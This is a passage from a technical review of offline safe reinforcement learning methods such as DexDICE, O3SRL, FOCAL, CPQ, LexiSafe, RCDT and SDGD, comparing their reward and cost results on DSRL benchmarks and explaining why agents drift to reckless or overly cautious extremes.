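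The paper also tests both methods on ship navigation, using about two years of vessel records from the Singapore Strait. In the simulation, the agent steers one ship to its destination while other ships follow their recorded paths. The agent incurs a cost whenever its ship comes within 555 metres of another vessel. The human captains came that close in 30% of time steps, BCRL in 26% and CAPS in 23%. BCRL reached the destination in 88% of episodes and CAPS in 73%, though CAPS's success rate varied a lot between training runs.

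### Learning from two kinds of demonstration

CAPS and BCRL both need a recorded reward and cost for every step. *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a few demonstrations that perform well but may be unsafe, a few that are safe but may perform poorly, and a larger pool of unlabelled recordings. An earlier method, Safe CoR, also used two sets of demonstrations, but according to Seo and colleagues it needs reward and cost signals as well as practice in the environment.

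DexDICE trains one policy and doesn't switch between two. Let $d_\pi$ record how often a policy π takes each action in each state, and let $d_P$ and $d_S$ do the same for the high-performing and the safe demonstrators. The goal is

$$\min_\pi\ D(d_\pi\,\|\,d_P)\quad\text{such that}\quad \operatorname{supp}(d_\pi)\subseteq\operatorname{supp}(d_S),$$

where D measures how far the policy's behaviour is from that of the high performers, and the support, supp, is the set of state-action pairs that occur at all. The policy should act as much like the high performers as it can while using only actions that the safe demonstrators also took in the same states.

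The constraint does not depend on how often the safe demonstrators took each action. Suppose that in some state they braked 95% of the time and turned left 5% of the time, while the high performers always turned left. DexDICE can turn left every time, whereas a method that penalised any departure from the safe demonstrators' action frequencies would brake often.

DexDICE trains one network to distinguish the safe demonstrations from the unlabelled pool and another to distinguish the high-performing ones from the same pool. It sets its safety threshold to reject about 1% of the steps in the safe demonstrations. It then weights each recorded action based on both networks and on where the action leads, and trains a policy by weighted imitation, much as IQL does.

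To test this on DSRL, Seo and colleagues labelled each episode by its total reward and cost, then drew 10 high-performing and 10 safe episodes per task. DexDICE never used the reward or cost signals, but the researchers used them to choose its demonstrations. It was safe on 31 of the 38 tasks, and its average normalised reward was 0.37 in Safety-Gymnasium, 0.59 in Bullet-Safety-Gym and 0.50 in MetaDrive. These rewards are at least as high as those of CAPS with IQL, although the two studies set their cost limits differently.

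The support constraint improved reward more than safety. A version that instead matched how often the safe demonstrators took each action was safe on 32 tasks, one more than DexDICE, but earned 0.10 to 0.17 less reward in each suite.

DexDICE can't succeed if the two groups of demonstrators share no behavior. If the high performers always take the fast route and the safe demonstrators always take the slow one, no policy can imitate the first group while using only the second group's actions. CAPS could still combine the two by switching partway. In controlled tests on six tasks, DexDICE worked with a wide range of data, but it performed poorly when there were only two safe demonstrations or when only 5% of the high-performing demonstrations were safe. It also doesn't accept a cost limit when it acts, so a designer who wants to allow more cost has to choose different demonstrations and train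 again.

Seo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an ideal policy that satisfies the constraint exactly never enters the unsafe region, with high probability over the data. The policy they actually train draws its actions from a bell curve that covers every possible action, so it always has some chance of choosing one outside the safe set. Replacing each such action with a nearby safe one reduces this risk but can't eliminate it, because the agent may reach a state that the safe demonstrators never visited.

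They also tried DexDICE on a wheeled robot that had to reach a goal past two obstacles. One person recorded 114 drives with a joystick, including 10 aggressive and 10 cautious ones. In ten trials, DexDICE reached the goal every time in about 17 seconds and never came too close to an obstacle. A policy cloned from the cautious drives failed twice, took 36 seconds when it succeeded, and was too close to an obstacle 3.8% of the time. Ten trials are too few to establish a low failure rate, since a robot with a 25% failure rate would still succeed ten times in a row about 6% of the time.

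## Why do agents trained on reward and cost together still end up at one extreme?

In the first DSRL results, from 2023, many agents trained on both signals ended up at one extreme, although they could have landed anywhere between the reward agent and the cost agent. For example, Liu and colleagues found that CPQ, the constrained algorithm of Xu and colleagues, had a normalised reward of 0.37 and a normalised cost of 12.51 on CarButton2. A policy cloned from all the recordings, without using the cost signal, had a cost of only 1.24. On MetaDrive, CPQ failed in the opposite way. Its scores on all nine tasks, listed by Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, average −0.06 for reward and 0.06 for cost.

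Under MetaDrive's three limits, a normalised cost of 0.06 is about one unit of cost per episode. CPQ trains on reward as well as cost, but its car probably still leaves the road or crashes soon after it starts, like those of most of the SAC+BC cost agents there.

Liu and colleagues attribute these extremes to errors in the estimated cost, which make an agent reckless when the estimates are too low and overly cautious when they are too high.

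The same algorithm can reach either extreme on the same task, with the same data and cost limit, because of chance differences between training runs. Chemingui and colleagues (2025) tested CCAC, an algorithm that takes the cost limit as an input, on BallCircle with a limit of 5. Over three training runs, its normalised cost averaged 10.19 with a standard deviation of 17.65. Costs can't be negative, so three runs can only produce that spread if two had almost no cost and the third had about 30 times the limit. CPQ's scores on DroneRun show the same pattern, with two runs near zero and one at about seven times the limit.

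### A multiplier that chases a moving policy

Many constrained algorithms adjust the Lagrange multiplier λ during training. After each round, they apply a rule such as

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\hat C-\kappa)\},$$

where $\hat C$ is the policy's estimated cost and η is a step size. The penalty rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under.

In the four-route example with κ = 5, suppose η = 1 and the car always takes the best route for the current λ. At λ = 0 it takes the fast route, which has a cost of 8, so λ rises to 3. At λ = 3 the slow route is best, and its cost is 0, so λ drops back to 0 and the car returns to the fast route. The car switches between these two extremes forever and never takes the detour.

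If the policy responds at once and η = 0.1, λ settles into alternating between 0.3 and 0.6, and the car alternates between the fast route and the detour. If the network instead needs 20 updates to change its route, λ has reached 6 by then, far above the 2.5 at which the slow route becomes best, so training can stop with the policy at either extreme.

Offline training adds another problem because $\hat C$ is only an estimate, and a moderate error in it can push the agent to either extreme. If even the fast route has an estimated cost of 4, λ falls to zero and stays there, so the agent pursues only reward. If the estimated cost never drops below 6, whatever the policy does, λ keeps rising until reward hardly matters.

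Chemingui and colleagues blame the oscillation and the near-zero rewards of Lagrangian methods on having to solve two intertwined problems at once. Their remedy, O3SRL, treats training as a game between two players. One player is an ordinary offline algorithm that maximises a combined reward,

$$r'=r-\lambda\big(c-(1-\gamma)\kappa\big),$$

where γ is the discount factor and $(1-\gamma)\kappa$ is the cost allowance for one step. The other player chooses λ to make the first player's total as low as possible. It uses a no-regret algorithm, which means that over many rounds its average result approaches that of the best single λ in hindsight. Chemingui and colleagues prove that the average policy and the average λ come close to solving the constrained problem. The remaining error is the offline algorithm's own error plus the average regret, which shrinks as training goes on.

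In practice, the second player picks the penalty λ from a short list, usually five values between 0 and 5, and draws again after every ten small updates to the policy. It becomes more likely to repeat a value that led to a low combined reward. When the policy is over the cost limit, larger penalties lower the combined reward more, so the player shifts towards them.

This version departs from the theorem by not training the policy fully in each round and by keeping the last policy instead of the average. It may work because ten updates barely change the policy, so the policy in effect trains on an average of many recent penalties. Results with only two penalty values, presumably 0 and 5, support this explanation. O3SRL was still safe on all six tasks tested, and its rewards were at most 0.09 below those with five values.

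With a cost limit of 5, O3SRL was safe on all eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, with an average reward of 0.51. CAPS was safe on six, with an average of 0.43. BEAR-Lag, a Lagrangian method, was safe on one task, where it earned almost no reward.

On DroneCircle with a cost limit of 40, the third of five fixed λ values gave a reward of 0.82 at a normalised cost of 1.88, and the fourth gave 0.52 at 0.08. O3SRL, which adjusts λ, landed between them, with a reward of 0.65 at a cost of 0.85. With a limit of 5, O3SRL's reward was 0.49, while the best fixed value gave 0.47 at zero cost. The main advantage of O3SRL at this limit is that nobody has to test several finished policies in the simulator to find the right λ.

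The designer still has to choose the largest penalty on the list. When Chemingui and colleagues lowered the largest penalty from 5 to 2, O3SRL exceeded the cost limit on five of the eight tasks, reaching 13 times the limit on DroneCircle. Raising it to 10 kept the cost within the limit on all eight tasks but lowered the average reward to 0.46.

### Searching for low cost finds low estimates

Just as an agent that seeks reward favours overestimated actions, one that looks for low cost favours underestimated ones. Suppose that a car has three possible actions, each with a true later cost of 10, and that each estimate is independently and equally likely to be 6, 10 or 14. The chance that at least one of them is 6 is

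$$1-\left(\tfrac23\right)^3=\tfrac{19}{27}\approx 70\%,$$

and the lowest of the three averages about 7.3. If the limit is 8, the agent will usually believe that it has a safe action when it has none. As with reward, the error can then spread to earlier steps through the training targets.

An agent that maximises $Q^r-\lambda Q^c$ also favours actions whose cost it underestimates, and a higher λ strengthens that preference. Raising the penalty can therefore push the agent towards actions with mistaken estimates instead of towards safe ones.

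Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, address this with FOCAL, a method that estimates a hazard value, which measures the worst violation still to come, not the total cost. A state counts as feasible if some policy could avoid every further violation from there. FOCAL estimates the lowest hazard among the recorded actions in a state, using the same kind of asymmetric regression as IQL. It also trains two hazard networks and uses the higher estimate.

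In the example, using the higher of two independent estimates for each action raises the average lowest value from 7.3 to 9.5, close to the true 10. But if the car had only one action, the same rule would give an average of 11.8, which is too high. The right amount of correction depends on how many actions the agent compares and how noisy the estimates are, so a fixed rule that prevents recklessness on one task can cause excessive caution on another.

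FOCAL also doesn't use λ. Its policy learns from recorded steps to increase reward in feasible states and reduce the hazard in infeasible ones. When the trained agent acts, it generates several candidate actions, drops those it estimates will lead to a violation, and takes the remaining one with the highest reward value. The drawback is that FOCAL treats any cost as a violation. The cost limit affects only its score, so a more generous limit doesn't let it earn more reward.

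### Treating unfamiliar actions as unsafe

CPQ assigns a high cost to untested actions because a falsely low cost estimate would make them dangerous. It first trains a separate network to recognise recorded actions, then raises the estimated cost of any unfamiliar action the policy proposes, with a target of one and a half times the cost limit. When it learns reward values, it counts the future reward as zero if the next action's estimated cost exceeds the limit.

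Xu and colleagues acknowledge that raising the cost estimates for unfamiliar actions also raises them for recorded actions close by. Suppose that the fastest recorded driving has a true later cost of 5 under a limit of 20, and that CPQ gives slightly faster, unrecorded driving a cost of 30. A smooth network may then estimate the recorded action's cost at 22, which rules it out. The most rewarding actions are often at the edge of the data, so the agent may lose the behaviour it should copy. In early experiments, these distorted estimates worked badly in an ordinary Lagrangian objective, so Xu and colleagues used a yes-or-no test instead.

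That test can still keep the agent from improving. If nearly every action the policy proposes fails it, those actions all have a value of zero, so their values don't show which one is better. This could explain CPQ's results on MetaDrive, although the scores alone can't confirm it.

CPQ values unsafe actions at zero to discourage them, but this can also make it reckless. Zero is a pessimistic value only if rewards are never negative, which Xu and colleagues assume. But a car in a DSRL navigation task loses reward whenever it moves away from its goal. If every safe action has a negative value, CPQ favours an unsafe action valued at zero. Nobody has shown that this caused the high costs on the button tasks.

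FOCAL uses the same squared penalty as SAC+BC to limit how far each action can move from a recorded one. It doesn't label unfamiliar actions as unsafe, and an unrecorded action remains available if it is close to a recorded one. Unlike SAC+BC, FOCAL divides the reward values by their average size, so changing the units of reward doesn't change how strongly the penalty restrains the policy.

### Learning safety first and reward second

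A designer could also train the agent to be safe and then train it to earn reward. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LexiSafe*, do this with a single policy network. In the first phase, the network learns as an IQL cost agent does. In the second phase, it imitates each recorded action with the weight

$$\exp(\beta_r A^r-\lambda A^c),$$

where $A^r$ and $A^c$ are the reward and cost advantages, and $\beta_r$ sets how strongly reward counts.

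If λ were zero, the second phase would be ordinary IQL reward training and would gradually overwrite what the network had learned about safety, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A second phase that is too strict would leave the agent overly cautious. In the four-route example with κ = 2, the first phase leads to the slow route or to waiting. If the second phase could choose only among the routes with the lowest possible cost, the best it could do is the slow route, which earns 3. To reach the detour, which earns 8, it must be allowed to add cost up to the limit. LexiSafe's formal goal allows this, because the second phase may choose any policy within the limit.

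The priority on safety therefore depends on λ, and LexiSafe adjusts λ with the same rule as a Lagrangian method. Yang and colleagues suggest estimating the policy's cost from a random batch of recordings. But simply averaging the recorded costs in the batch would measure the old agents' cost instead of the new policy's, so λ would keep rising or falling whatever the new policy does. The published procedure also alternates between the phases at every training step, which makes it closer to training on both objectives at once than the phrase "safety first" suggests.

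The theory doesn't rule out forgetting. One theorem bounds the cost of the policy that the first phase produces, and another bounds the reward that the final policy gives up, but neither bounds the final policy's cost.

The experiments are more encouraging. LexiSafe was safe on all 12 tasks in its main comparison, with an average reward of 0.79 on five velocity tasks and 0.61 on seven Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks. Yang and colleagues say they followed the DSRL protocol but don't give numerical cost limits. Two earlier methods were also safe on all 12 tasks. One of them, LSPC-O, earned 0.77 and 0.54, so LexiSafe improved the reward but not the number of safe tasks.

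Yang and colleagues also tested a version for several costs on one MetaDrive task, ranking crashes first, speeding second and reward last. This version met both cost limits. They compared it with IQL trained on a weighted sum, keeping the weight on speeding at 1 and raising the weight on crashes as high as 5,000. None of the weights gave a satisfactory policy, and raising the crash weight didn't reliably reduce crashes.

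### Results in 2026

Two other methods from 2026 take the cost limit as an input, so one trained model can work with several limits. RCDT, by Bai and colleagues, extends the Constrained Decision Transformer. That model does not reliably meet a target of high reward and low cost if few recorded episodes achieve both. RCDT therefore gives those episodes more weight, and adds a reward value and an adjustable cost penalty to the training objective.

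*Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SDGD, which plans a stretch of behaviour at a time. It starts from random noise and gradually refines it until it resembles recorded behaviour. The cost limit and the reward guide this refinement in different ways. SDGD makes one prediction with the limit as an input and one without it, then exaggerates the difference, which steers the plan towards recorded behaviour within the limit. A separate reward network nudges the plan towards higher reward. To stop this network from nudging plans towards hazards, Chen and colleagues train it with a large deduction for any plan that incurs cost in its first few steps.

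The table gives the cost limits, the number of safe tasks and the average normalised reward in each suite.

| Method | Limits: Safety-Gymnasium | Limits: other suites | Safe tasks | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCDT | 20, 40, 80 (averaged) | 10, 20, 40 (averaged) | 29 of 34 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| SDGD | 10 | 10 | 36 of 38 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
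| FOCAL | 10 | 5 | 26 of 26 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.35 |

The counts of safe tasks aren't comparable, because the limits and the tasks differ. Even on the 34 tasks that Bai and colleagues used, the original Constrained Decision Transformer was safe on 23 under their averaged limits but on only 16 in Chen and colleagues' test with a limit of 10.

SDGD and FOCAL can be compared fairly on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, where both had a cost limit of 10. Both were safe on all nine, and the average reward was 0.47 for FOCAL and 0.35 for SDGD. FOCAL and O3SRL can also be compared fairly on the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks with a limit of 5. Both were safe on all eight, and the average reward was 0.54 for FOCAL and 0.51 for O3SRL.

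The choice of tasks also affects the totals. RCDT's results leave out the four button tasks, on which CPQ had some of its highest costs. FOCAL's results leave out Safety-Gymnasium's four circle tasks. FISOR, an earlier method that FOCAL builds on, was safe on all 26 of FOCAL's tasks, but Bai and colleagues report that its costs on the circle tasks were 10 to 18 times the limit. FOCAL might do better on the circle tasks, but its perfect score doesn't cover them.

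Many safe agents earn very little reward. SDGD's reward is below 0.1 on 8 of its 36 safe tasks. On Walker2dVelocity, it earned 0.09 while using 98% of its cost allowance, whereas CAPS earned 0.80 at almost no cost in the same comparison. FOCAL earned −0.01 and 0.00 on the two CarButton tasks. At least on CarButton1, safety doesn't require such a low reward, since people earned far more at zero cost.

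In a July 2026 study of successor representations, which predict how often a policy will visit each state, most baselines in multi-room tasks also had either high reward and high cost or low reward and low cost.

### Where the gains came from

Stricter evaluation can't explain why more agents now count as safe, since a lower limit makes the test harder to pass. But it changes which methods look best. A method that aims for zero cost, such as FOCAL, loses little under a limit of 5 or 10, but it can't use the extra allowance under a limit of 80. RCDT can use it, and on 9 of its 29 safe tasks its normalised cost is between 0.95 and 0.99. Staying this close to the limit is efficient, but another set of training runs could put several of those tasks over it.

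There is little sign that cost estimates have become much more accurate. Chen and colleagues found that when a network was trained to predict the cost of unfinished plans, its predictions had a low and unstable correlation with the true cost. They designed SDGD to avoid depending on such a network. It requests safety through the input and uses a reward network to steer towards high reward, and it was safe on all five tasks tested. When they swapped these roles, using a cost network to steer towards safety and the input to request high reward, the agent broke the cost limit on all five.

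Keswani and colleagues tested how the policy uses the estimates separately from how accurate the estimates are. They kept FOCAL's reward and hazard networks but trained the policy with exponential weights, as IQL does. A small error in an advantage can greatly change its exponential weight, so a few overrated actions can dominate training. On AntVelocity and DroneCircle, this version exceeded the limit at several points during training, while FOCAL stayed below it. FOCAL did better on these tasks because its policy was less sensitive to the errors that remained in the estimates.

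Better use of the recordings seems to explain much of the rest. TraC sorts recorded episodes into desirable and undesirable ones, then imitates the first group and avoids the second. In Bai and colleagues' comparison, it was safe on 30 of the 34 tasks, one more than RCDT, with average rewards of 0.46, 0.61 and 0.53 in the three suites. RCDT earned more reward in every suite, most clearly in MetaDrive, where it also improved on the original transformer's 0.40. It is harder to tell which part of RCDT produced these gains, since Bai and colleagues tested its parts separately on three velocity tasks, where agents can usually avoid cost without losing much reward.

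The new methods still have settings that trade reward against cost. In MetaDrive, with SDGD's strongest reward guidance, moving from the weakest to the strongest emphasis on the cost limit lowered the reward from 0.51 to 0.31 and the normalised cost from 1.84 to 0.21. Chen and colleagues found a wide range of safe settings in between, so SDGD is easier to tune than a single fine that flips the agent from one extreme to the other.

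Differences between training runs remain a problem even for agents that count as safe. On CarGoal2, FOCAL's normalised cost averaged 0.65 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.10, so two runs must have had almost no cost and the third nearly twice the limit. O3SRL's normalised cost on DroneRun, 0.68 with a standard deviation of 1.18, implies the same split. Each paper counts its result as safe, but a designer who trained only one agent would have had a one-in-three chance of getting the unsafe one.
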